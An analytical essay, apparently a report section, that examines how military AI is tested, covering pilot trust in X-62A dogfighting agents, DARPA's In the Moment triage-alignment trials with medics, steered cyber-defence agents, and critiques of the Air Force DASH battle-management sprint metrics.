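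Testers could build a new scale from Shield AI's debriefing questions by putting them in a fixed order, perhaps beginning with whether the pilot had to intervene. But they would first have to agree on what counts as an intervention, and according to the article, current regulations and guidance lack standard terms for this.

### Measuring pilots' trust

Air Combat Evolution also measured whether pilots trusted an agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Researchers at the University of Iowa did much of this work, recording what the pilots did as well as asking for their opinions.

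Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. An agent flew the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a mission-management task. The researchers tracked when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked over to check on it, and their mental workload. They compared these measures with conventional trust ratings and concluded that they could measure indicators of trust in real time. They left for future work the question of whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

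That missing step is the one a tester most needs, because a pilot who seldom checks a reliable agent can produce the same eye-tracking record as one who seldom checks a faulty agent. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge independently how well the agent was flying.

A later experiment shows how trust in an AI can change even when the AI's quality does not. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots carry out combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent appeared to control the aircraft, though its control was simulated. When the pilots had a system that helped them divide their attention between the agent and their other work, their performance and trust rose and their workload fell. The system did not fly the aircraft, so the pilots presumably trusted the agent more without any improvement in its flying.

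Trust still matters to the Air Force, because pilots may refuse to use a system they distrust. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist drone wingmen unless they were satisfied the aircraft were safe. But several of these projects set out to increase trust. The head of Skunk Works told Defense One that exercises like Have Remy are part of getting people comfortable with AI. If they succeed, trust scores will rise whether or not the software improves. Crews can also trust an unsafe system, as the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 probably did.

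Pilots' trust in an AI agent would be better evidence of its quality if testers showed that pilots trust better agents more. Testers could give pilots a good agent and a deliberately weakened one, without saying which was which, and see whether they trusted the weakened one less. The same check would help with the trust ratings that DARPA has collected from military medics.

### Kendall's case for letting the AI fight

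Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, flew in the X-62A in May 2024. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* records that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test flight. At a discussion in July 2026, he argued that machines can outperform human operators in some situations, and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, who is still serving, told senators that a robot fighter will at some point be better than a crewed one, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*.

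Dogfighting suits the argument because a pilot who has to approve each turn would lose the advantage of the AI's speed. But Kendall says in Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) that trust has to build up over time, through simulations and exercises. He is encouraged by simulated battles involving Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. He says pilots with CCAs are soundly beating those without them, and losing no crewed fighters.

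Those battles compare pilots with drones to pilots without them, so they are evidence for adding drones to a formation. They don't show that an AI would do better than a pilot in the same aircraft. They are also simulations, as were the five straight wins in 2020 by an agent that had not learned to preserve its own aircraft.

Flying a real jet answers part of that objection, but the X-62A's dogfights were still very different from combat. Valpiani, now a brigadier general managing DARPA's follow-on programme, told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information, supplied by simulation rather than live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, also noted that the aircraft had not been tested in contested conditions or against uncooperative adversaries. Safety rules shaped the fights too, with both sides wanting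 to avoid a collision and nobody trying to kill the X-62A's crew.

The Air Force has since partly dealt with the sensor problem. In April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor and made 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Reaching a good position behind a training jet is easier than defeating an enemy that jams the sensor and shoots back. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel campaign in which the school tested stricter software rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that their users set.

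DARPA's follow-on programme, AI Reinforcements, made its first autonomous flight in July 2026, in an F-16 that keeps its ordinary sensors and flight software. A test pilot took off, gave control to the AI and took control back for the landing. DARPA plans to train the agents much as the Air Force trains new pilots, starting with one-against-one dogfights and building up to four-against-four combat at long range, with electronic warfare added along the way. The agents will have to work with the same incomplete and sometimes deceptive information as a human pilot.

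Kendall worries that the Air Force will treat early setbacks in large exercises as an excuse to retreat. But some setbacks would be valuable because they would show whether a watching pilot can catch a serious mistake.

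## Military medics and DARPA's In the Moment programme

When the X-62A's test pilots said an AI closed in too fast, other pilots would probably have agreed. Triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, is harder to judge because experienced medics often disagree about it. In 2022 DARPA, which also ran the X-62A dogfights, announced In the Moment, a programme to build and test AI for such decisions. The programme's researchers measure how a medic decides, set an AI to decide the same way, and then ask medics whether they would hand decisions over to it.

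### Testing without an answer key

Testers usually score an AI by comparing its answers with correct ones. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), explains that this doesn't work in triage because trusted experts disagree and there may be no right answer. Suppose two casualties have equally serious wounds, and one of them shot the other. Some medics would treat the victim first, while others would treat whoever they reached first. Neither group has made a medical mistake, so an accuracy score would only show whether the AI agreed with the medic who wrote the answer key.

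DARPA took its solution from medical imaging, where radiologists can disagree about the edge of an organ or a diseased area. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), imaging researchers compare a computer's outlines with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the computer's outlines fall within that range over many trials, the researchers count them as comparable to a human's. The analogy is imperfect because a tumour has a real edge even when radiologists can't agree on it, whereas there may be no correct answer about which of two patients should have had priority.

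The programme aims for AI with a human off the loop, meaning nobody approves or watches its decisions. DARPA chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure medics, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the AI (DARPA, 2023). A fifth company, CACI, runs the evaluation, and DARPA's rules barred the evaluator from doing either of the other jobs. This is a better arrangement than in the Have Remy flights, where the participants assessed their own work, although researchers from Kitware and BBN co-wrote the medic results.

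### From interviews to a profile

To find out where experts differ, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew on interviews with triage experts and earlier psychology research to choose six decision-maker attributes. These are tendencies that lead people to different choices, such as continuing care, the tendency to stay with a current patient rather than switch to a new one. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios in which each option showed a high or low level of an attribute.

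The programme has changed its list of attributes several times. The trial with military medics used four:

- Merit focus: how far a person prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far a person favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far a person puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far a person prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

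Researchers measure how a medic makes decisions by presenting set scenarios and recording the choices. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario. They asked fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve that shows how often the person leans each way, and how strongly. An average would hide some differences, because a medic who always leans moderately towards saving the most lives could have the same average as one who leans completely that way in half the cases and not at all in the rest.

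The alignment score compares the medic's pattern of decisions with the AI's. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution of choices, Q is the AI's and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m).

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, so a low divergence means high alignment. If a medic favours the less blameworthy patient in 80 percent of scenarios, an AI that does so in 70 percent has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that does so in 20 percent has a divergence of 0.28.

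Because the formula compares overall patterns, it can miss disagreements about particular patients. If the medic and the AI each favour the less blameworthy patient in eight scenarios out of ten, the divergence is zero, even if they make their two exceptions in different scenarios and so disagree in four of the ten.

### One scenario, two medics

In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, the only emergency medical technician in a rural area is outside a shop, loading a wounded person into an ambulance that has room for one patient. The technician's partner reports another patient in equally serious condition inside the shop. The police say that the patient in the ambulance is an armed robber and the one in the shop is the clerk he shot.

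Hu and colleagues steered language models with written instructions that defined an attribute and described a high or low level of it. When told to value continuing care highly, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 kept the robber in the ambulance because he was already being treated. To make the answers steadier, the researchers also sampled answers under the opposite instruction and counted each one against the option chosen. Across all the scenarios, the model's choices matched the target about half the time without steering, compared with 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones with steering.

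Adams, Hu and colleagues' *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a newer method in which the language model only scores each option on each attribute, from 0 to 1. A formula then makes the final choice by picking the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. The invented numbers below show how this would work for the ambulance.

| | Merit focus | Continuing care |
|---|---|---|
| Option: keep the robber | 0.1 | 0.9 |
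| Option: take the clerk instead | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Profile of medic A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Profile of medic B | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Medic A's profile is √(0.7² + 0.5²) = 0.86 from keeping the robber and √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32 from taking the clerk, so an AI set to that profile takes the clerk. For medic B the distances are 0.22 and 0.92, so the same AI set to medic B's profile keeps the robber. A reviewer who disagrees with the choice can check whether the error is in the model's scores or in the profile.

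The scenario also shows why one question is not enough to measure how a person makes decisions. A medic who keeps treating the robber may value continuity of care, or may refuse to consider blame.

### The trial with military medics

McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* reports results for 64 of the 75. Each participant first responded to scenarios that measured the four attributes. The researchers then chose the AI profiles most and least like that participant. The participant saw decisions by these aligned and misaligned AIs and by an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each AI.

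The aligned AI came significantly closer to its target than the baseline did on all four attributes and on combined profiles taken from real participants.

Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was weak (r = .22 when the AI's profile covered a single attribute and r = .23 when it covered several). In both cases, alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The rest presumably reflects things like how trusting each person is in general, the details of the scenario and chance.

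When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because a medic who trusts two systems almost equally still has to pick one, and a small difference in trust can decide most choices if nearly everyone leans the same way. In a simple comparison of two groups of equal size, a correlation of .22 means their average ratings differ by less than half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread).

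DARPA had set preliminary targets for both measures. The 85 percent matches its second-phase target for delegation, its term for handing over a decision. For the link between alignment and trust, it wanted an intraclass correlation, a statistic closely related to r, of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. The trial's correlations are below both correlation targets.

DARPA's call for proposals defines the 85 percent target as a preference for the aligned AI over the baseline AI. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it differently, as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. Under DARPA's definition, a medic who would never delegate to either AI still counts towards the 85 percent if they prefer the aligned one. Evaluators could measure willingness to delegate more directly by also letting medics keep the decision or give it to a colleague.

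Earlier results were less consistent. Cohn and colleagues ran a trial with 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found no significant link between alignment and trust. They concluded that they had asked too few questions and that participants had found the scenarios unclear. In the next study they added estimates of injury severity and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. Alignment then predicted trust for one of the two attributes tested, the priority given to saving the most lives. The link for the other, the priority given to patients' later quality of life, became clear only after the researchers recalculated the scores by a new method. Because they developed this method after a disappointing result, a new trial is needed to confirm it. The military trial supports the general link between alignment and trust, but it tested other attributes.

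People without medical training show the same preference. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 such civilians. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 among those recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace and .15 among those recruited through Reddit. The medics' preference may therefore owe little to their expertise, and perhaps people simply like to see others decide as they would.

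Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) later ran its own trials with the programme's tools in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was an AI. The account, published in March 2026, gives no results.

### From the questionnaire to virtual reality

A medic might say in a questionnaire that they would stay with a patient under fire, but run for cover in a real emergency. McVay and colleagues therefore tested whether the attribute scores predicted what people did in a virtual-reality emergency, where they had more freedom to act. The scores predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged patients for priority. The scores also predicted effects related to distance and to a sudden threat. McVay and colleagues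 don't report in the presentation how large any of these effects were.

This is useful evidence that a profile reflects more than how a medic answers questions. It supports the measurement of the medic, but does not show whether an AI with that profile would make good decisions.

### What the medics' preference leaves out

None of these trials measured whether patients would fare better. A medic with poor judgement would presumably also prefer an AI that shared it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes the general point that a person deciding whether to delegate has to weigh an AI's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions open to it. An AI that shares a medic's priorities but misjudges blood loss, for example, would be a dangerous substitute for the medic.

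Testers could separate the two with the check proposed for pilots' trust in AI. They would offer each medic a weakened AI that matches the medic's profile but overlooks internal bleeding. If medics still preferred it to a competent AI with different priorities, their willingness to delegate would be a poor measure of an AI's quality.

The programme also has some of the tools it would need to estimate outcomes. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes software that simulates patients with different injuries and vital signs. Evaluators could run the same casualties through the aligned and baseline systems and compare the expected deaths. The comparison would show how many more deaths to expect from a particular preference, though it would not settle whom to treat first when two patients are equally hurt.

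### Whose profile, and which parts of it

DARPA's call for proposals gives two examples of whose judgement an AI might copy. For soldiers with little medical training, it would copy a group of carefully chosen experts. In a combat hospital, it would copy the commander, who would probably be answerable for the AI's decisions.

The argument for matching the AI to the commander is that responsibility and judgement stay with the same person. But the trial matched the AI to the individual medic who rated it. A medic whose commander has different priorities would be using an AI misaligned with their own, and the trial suggests that they would trust it a little less.

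A group profile has a different problem. It can leave out disagreement that the programme set out to preserve. In the first phase, DARPA required the AI to match only the largest cluster of experts, and expected evaluators to supply a pool of perhaps three to five people. With five experts, the largest cluster could be three of them, or even two, and the AI would ignore the rest.

Some attributes probably should not be copied. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows medics to put one wounded person ahead of another only for urgent medical reasons. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, where the rule gives less guidance. But steering a model towards an attribute can also override the severity of injuries. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a demonstration of steered language models, a thief has worse injuries than the person who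 tried to stop him. The baseline system treats the thief first because of his injuries, while the system steered towards moral merit treats the other person first. A system steered to favour its own unit could pass over a badly wounded enemy in the same way, which would break the convention.

It is also strange for an AI to copy a medic's concern for personal safety, because that caution protects the medic. If the AI controls a machine, the same caution puts the patient at greater risk to protect equipment. If it directs a different medic, it uses one person's tolerance for danger to decide how much danger another person faces.

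An unsteered AI would not be neutral. Hu and colleagues found that one unsteered model, Falcon, chose options with a high level of an attribute 61 percent of the time. Attributes such as affiliation focus are therefore still worth measuring, even if nobody should copy them from a medic. An army could fix them at a lawful level for every system and let commanders adjust only the other attributes.

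### Judgement collected in advance

In the Moment collects people's judgements before an emergency so that the AI doesn't have to wait for them during it. DARPA wanted a method that needs at most hundreds of questions, which a medic or commander would answer before deployment. The AI could then apply the answers to each new casualty. One set of answers can guide any number of decisions.

However, the medic has to answer without seeing the actual casualties, and judgements made in advance can fit the real situation badly, as Patriot's missile criteria did in Iraq. A triage profile covers only the attributes researchers thought to measure. If casualties arrive contaminated with an unfamiliar chemical, the choice may depend on something the profile leaves out. A medic on the spot could stop and reconsider, but nobody is watching a human-off-the-loop system to do the same.

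Cohn and colleagues assume that a person's attributes stay stable even when their behaviour changes. A medic who wants to save the most lives may start with patients who are likely to survive, then turn to the most critical ones once enough others are safe. To copy that medic, the AI has to switch at the same point. The later study used six questions per scenario, which seems too few to show where that point is.

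*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports the same worry about unforeseen situations, and another about blame. When someone dies, the family may want to know that the person responsible did their best. A commander who answered a questionnaire months earlier could only claim to have done their best when answering it.

### The second phase and cyber defence

DARPA originally planned to focus the second phase on mass casualties. According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber security, where attacks can also move too fast for people to approve each response. The priorities there are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping services running).

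*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent trained to defend a simulated network. The agent's reward left out the servers most important to the three priorities. The researchers then steered the trained agent by mixing its own choice of action with one that served a chosen priority. A setting called α controls the mix, from 0 (only the agent's choice) to 1 (only the action that serves the priority). An operator could change α during an attack without retraining the agent.

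The researchers set the priorities themselves, and no cyber operators rated the results, so the study doesn't show whether operators would delegate to such an agent. But it does measure damage, which the medic trial could not. These are the results on a network of 16 computers when the priority was confidentiality:

| Defender | Alignment score | Damage to priority servers (lower is better) | Ordinary defence score (closer to 0 is better) |
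|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors the network | 0.00 | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Trained agent, no steering | 0.00 | 0.61 | −588 |
| Full steering (α = 1) | 1.00 | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Steering only while a priority server is under attack | 0.52 | 0.28 | −970 |
| Priority built into training | 0.90 | 0.27 | −723 |

The fully steered agent had a perfect alignment score, but its ordinary defence score was worse than that of a defender that only watched. The agent that switched to the priority only when a relevant server was hit had about half the alignment score, yet it limited the damage almost as well and did much less harm to the rest of the network. In this case the alignment score was a poor guide to how well an agent protected the network, which is a reason to be careful with alignment scores in triage, where nobody has yet compared them with outcomes.

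Building the priority into training looked like the best compromise on this network, but not on larger ones. When the priority was availability, the alignment score of agents trained this way fell from 0.89 on 16 computers to 0.06 on 46, while full steering stayed at 1.00. A tester who tried only the small network would probably have picked the method that failed on the larger one.

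## Air battle managers in the US Air Force's DASH experiments

Air battle managers direct aircraft in combat from a radar plane or a ground station. They follow incoming tracks and messages, decide which ones need action, and find aircraft and weapons for each job. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been bringing crews of air battle managers to Las Vegas, where software developers watch them work and build AI tools for them in about two weeks. The Air Force calls these events Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

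DARPA's triage researchers had no correct answers to compare decisions with. Battle plans are easier to mark, at least in part, because an aircraft either has the fuel to reach its target or it doesn't. The Air Force has therefore published the share of valid plans that people and machines produced. The best machine's share was much higher than people's, but the figures depend on judgements that the Air Force has hardly described.

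### One decision at a time

Each event takes its subject from a chart called the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. Colonel Jonathan Zall developed the chart in 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. It divides command and control into 52 functions, each made up of a decision and the information needed to make it. Thirteen of the functions belong to battle management, and the events so far have covered four of those.

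| Event | Function | What the software had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | Which actions towards an object are possible, desirable and permitted, and for how long |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match effectors | Which weapons or other assets could do the job, in ranked order |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | Which supporting assets, routes and timings the chosen weapon needs |
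| MASH, May 2026 | The three functions above, combined | A full chain from object to plan |
| DASH, July 2026 | Posture and sustain assets | Where forces have gaps, what each trade-off costs and how the enemy might respond |

Even one of these functions can take a lot of work. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager at DASH 2, said that a target may need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them.

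A narrow question helps the developers, who have time to write software for one decision but not for 13. It also makes the crew's comments easier to use, since a complaint about a weapon match can be traced to one piece of software. The drawback is that a tool can rank weapons sensibly and someone can still build a poor plan from the ranking.

According to the Air Force's notice for DASH 1, carried in SAM Daily's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), the organisers would measure how many decision opportunities the crew and its software recognised or missed, how fast they decided and how many errors they made. They would also ask how confident the operator was in the solution. The Air Force has since published figures on speed and some on errors, but little on confidence beyond remarks by participants.

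### Crews and coders in the same room

A sprint starts with a baseline run, in which the crew fights a simulated battle with the tools it uses at its home station while the developers watch. The developers then write software, test it with the crew in further simulations and revise it before a final run. At DASH 1, the final runs began eight days after the baseline.

Reporters watched part of DASH 2 for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers. Some developers ran through the simulation themselves while airmen explained what was happening. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, developers asked about code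 names, chat messages and who did what in a crew. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helped run the sprints, said companies used to pitch software made without input from battle managers, and it fell short of what the Air Force needed.

Mohan said the crews taught the companies the language they use. He also reported that tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which suggested that the Air Force needed to organise its data better. A battle manager at DASH could tell the programmer in the next chair about a problem and see a new version within days, much as the X-62A's pilots could.

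However, this method does not separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a design in which crews first fought without the software and then fought "similar but not identical" battles with it, so they had already practised by the second run. An experimenter would usually have half the crews use the software first, but the software does not exist at the start of a sprint. The organisers could instead have a crew fight without it again at the end, which would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

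Henley, a public affairs writer for the wing that oversees the squadron hosting the sprints, reports that average decision time at DASH 1 fell to a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Practice seems unlikely to explain such a large gain in speed, but it could easily hide or create a small difference in accuracy.

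### DASH 2 and the infrared weapon

The software produced far more output at DASH 2. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), published by the Department of War (the government's newer name for the Department of Defense), reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

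Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the Air Force team that leads the series, gave reporters a more mixed account a few days later. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crews had taken 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target in cloudy weather, when cloud can block the heat the sensor detects. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

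Both accounts can be true. The Department of War reports that the software offers 30 times as many options as a crew. If that is right and the software is wrong equally often, it also produces 30 times as many bad options. Matching the crews' error rate was a modest standard, because the problems involved Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations that many of the battle managers had never trained with.

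Missing weather data may explain more. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some experiments had produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force gave the software no weather variables. A person would consider the weather without being told to. If the scorers checked plans against the same data the software used, they would have counted a weapon that could not see through cloud as a correct match. Claude did not identify who had spotted such mistakes, but whoever did must have considered more than the data supplied.

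An expert who can explain one bad recommendation may correct many others that nobody has read. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads the DASH series, told DefenseScoop that one fix to one company's algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. At least two thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations therefore had a common cause. In a batch of 6,000, the fix would have corrected about 1,200 or more. However, Ohlund gave no results from a run with the corrected software.

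The validity rate across all recommendations may also be the wrong measure. The tools ranked their solutions by the commander's intent and the state of the battle, and a busy crew would presumably read only the top few. If 70 percent of a tool's recommendations are valid overall, those at the top of its list might be nearly all valid or might include most of the invalid ones. The Air Force has not published validity by rank.

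A harder problem is that crews are often least able to check the suggestions that add most to their own ideas. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, said that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft such as the RC-135, although a satellite might do the job without endangering an aircrew. He valued software that could suggest options he would not have considered, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A satellite specialist would need to judge a suggestion to use a satellite, and the crews in DASH 2 came from the Air Force.

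### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators tested tools that built whole courses of action. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding a new base for aircraft whose own base had been damaged. Others were obscure, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift.

Henley's official account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, allowing for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Crews typically took around 19 minutes. The organisers judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the crews' plans.

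The comparison is between the best tool and people in general. Seven teams built tools, but the Air Force has published a validity figure for only one of them. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores biases the comparison in favor of the tools. The Air Force could correct this by also publishing the average for all the tools or the score of the best crew.

Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. Most participants knew air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of radars and radios. But Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating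 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the group included both senior and junior people, so inexperience probably explains only part of the 48 percent.

The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress. The 48 percent is therefore a better estimate of how well battle managers would plan in a war than of how well they can plan. This caveat weakens the comparison least, because stress does not affect software, and that is a real advantage.

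Getting most of the companies' new software onto classified networks would have taken months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations of real weapons and sensors. Battle managers who knew the true figures could not rely on them. People and machines both received about 20 pages of briefing material, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets giving each missile's and jammer's chance of success. The crews were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered the numbers, while the best tools retained all of them.

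According to Ohlund, staff at the company whose tool scored 97 percent had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for the tool. The score therefore reflects their work as well as the software's planning, and in a war somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. It would be useful to know how the crews would have done with an equally well-prepared briefing. A searchable table of weapons, without AI, might have prevented many of their errors.

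DASH 3 also left the weakness from DASH 2 largely untested. Because of limits in the simulation, people introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The tools had to handle closures and delays, but Henley mentions no test of whether they would match an infrared weapon to a target obscured by cloud.

Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output presented as if it were sound. That is encouraging, although a plan can be free of invented facts and still fail. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. This is consistent with the official figure of 97 percent, which is the share of plans that passed, because Nguyen seems to have been describing how much of a plan was usable as it stood.

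According to Ohlund, none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The companies built these prototypes in two weeks in 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since then, so the prototypes' error rates are a poor guide to what a company could build now.

### Who judged the plans

More than half of the crews' plans were judged not viable or not tactically valid. The Air Force has not said publicly who judged them, how it defined the two terms, how many plans the judges looked at or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

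The Air Force's published material only slightly narrows the possibilities for how the plans were judged. At DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit that studies how people work with technology, collected data on the crews' performance, workload and teamwork. The host squadron analyses each sprint's results and passes them to senior officers. The call for proposals for DASH 3, carried by BidNet Direct, lists correctness and completeness among the criteria. According to the call, the software was expected to generate more plans than people could analyse by hand, so the judges may have rated only a sample, or a program may have checked the plans against rules.

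What the 97 percent means depends on how the plans were scored. If a program checked them against the briefing's tables of fuel, range and timing, a crew that misremembered a jammer's range by a few miles would fail, even if its idea was clever and easy to correct. A machine plan could pass despite sending a bomber along the route the enemy was most likely to watch, as long as its numbers were right. The scores would then mostly measure who remembered the tables, and Ohlund's explanation of the crews' errors suggests that memory mattered a great deal. If experienced planners instead judged whether each plan would achieve the commander's intent, the same scores would be much stronger evidence that the machine planned well.

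Knowing who wrote a plan could raise or lower its ratings. A battle manager who distrusts AI might look harder for faults in its plans, while an organiser who wants the series to succeed might look less hard. To hide the source from the raters, someone would have to copy all the plans into one format, since layout and thoroughness would probably reveal a machine's plans. The notice for DASH 1 reserved the government's right to analyse all the data from that sprint. If the Air Force also kept the plans from DASH 3, a new panel could still rate them without knowing their source.

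The way the judges counted also affects the comparison. Suppose a tool faces ten problems and produces 97 valid variations on plans for nine of them, plus three plans for the tenth that would all fail. It scores 97 percent, while a crew that writes one plan for each problem and gets nine right scores 90 percent, although both have solved nine problems. The share of problems with at least one valid plan would be easier to compare, but the Air Force has not published it.

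The Air Force also hasn't published the most important figure for the series, which is the validity of plans from crews using the software. Elizabeth Frost, the research psychologist who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on the sprints, said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. To show that, the Air Force would have to publish this figure alongside the validity of plans from crews alone and from the software alone. For DASH 3, it has published the figure for crews alone and, for one tool, the figure for the software alone. If crews working with the best tool chose plans that were 99 percent valid, their judgement would be adding something, but at 90 percent they would be rejecting good plans or spoiling them.

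None of this weakens the finding on speed, because measuring time doesn't require expert judgement. The difference in validity is probably also real, since 49 percentage points is a lot for rater bias alone to produce, but nobody outside the Air Force can tell how much of the difference reflects better planning.

Schultz might reply that this asks too much. He calls the sprints experiments, which people enter hoping to discover something, rather than tests, which they enter expecting to pass. Finney says the aim is to show that a process improved, not that one company beat another, and the Air Force uses the results to write requirements for software it may buy later. A rough figure may be enough for that purpose, but it is less adequate as support for Zall's claim, in the Department of War's account of DASH 2, that the sprint "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

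### What operators contributed in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions from 2025 in one two-week event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time, which partly addressed the lack of expertise Mucheberger had described. Henley (2026) says in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the organisers asked participants to act as "expert evaluators". The participants looked for limits in the software's reasoning and reported them to the developers sitting behind them.

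Frost reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans that the crews submitted in the second week. If the operators' advice had an effect, it should appear in that week, but that is also when practice should help most. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could finish five or six with the software.

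Each simulation linked tools from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. One tool decided what to do about an object, the next found a weapon, and a third built the plan. Errors can build up along this chain. If each tool were right nine times in ten and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The rest of the time, an error could reach the finished plan unless a crew member or a later tool caught it. A specialist who checks only the finished plan may not see that the first tool misread the object.

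The laboratory also gave every company's software the same screen layout. This makes operators' opinions more useful, because a crew's preference for one tool is less likely to come from a more attractive display.

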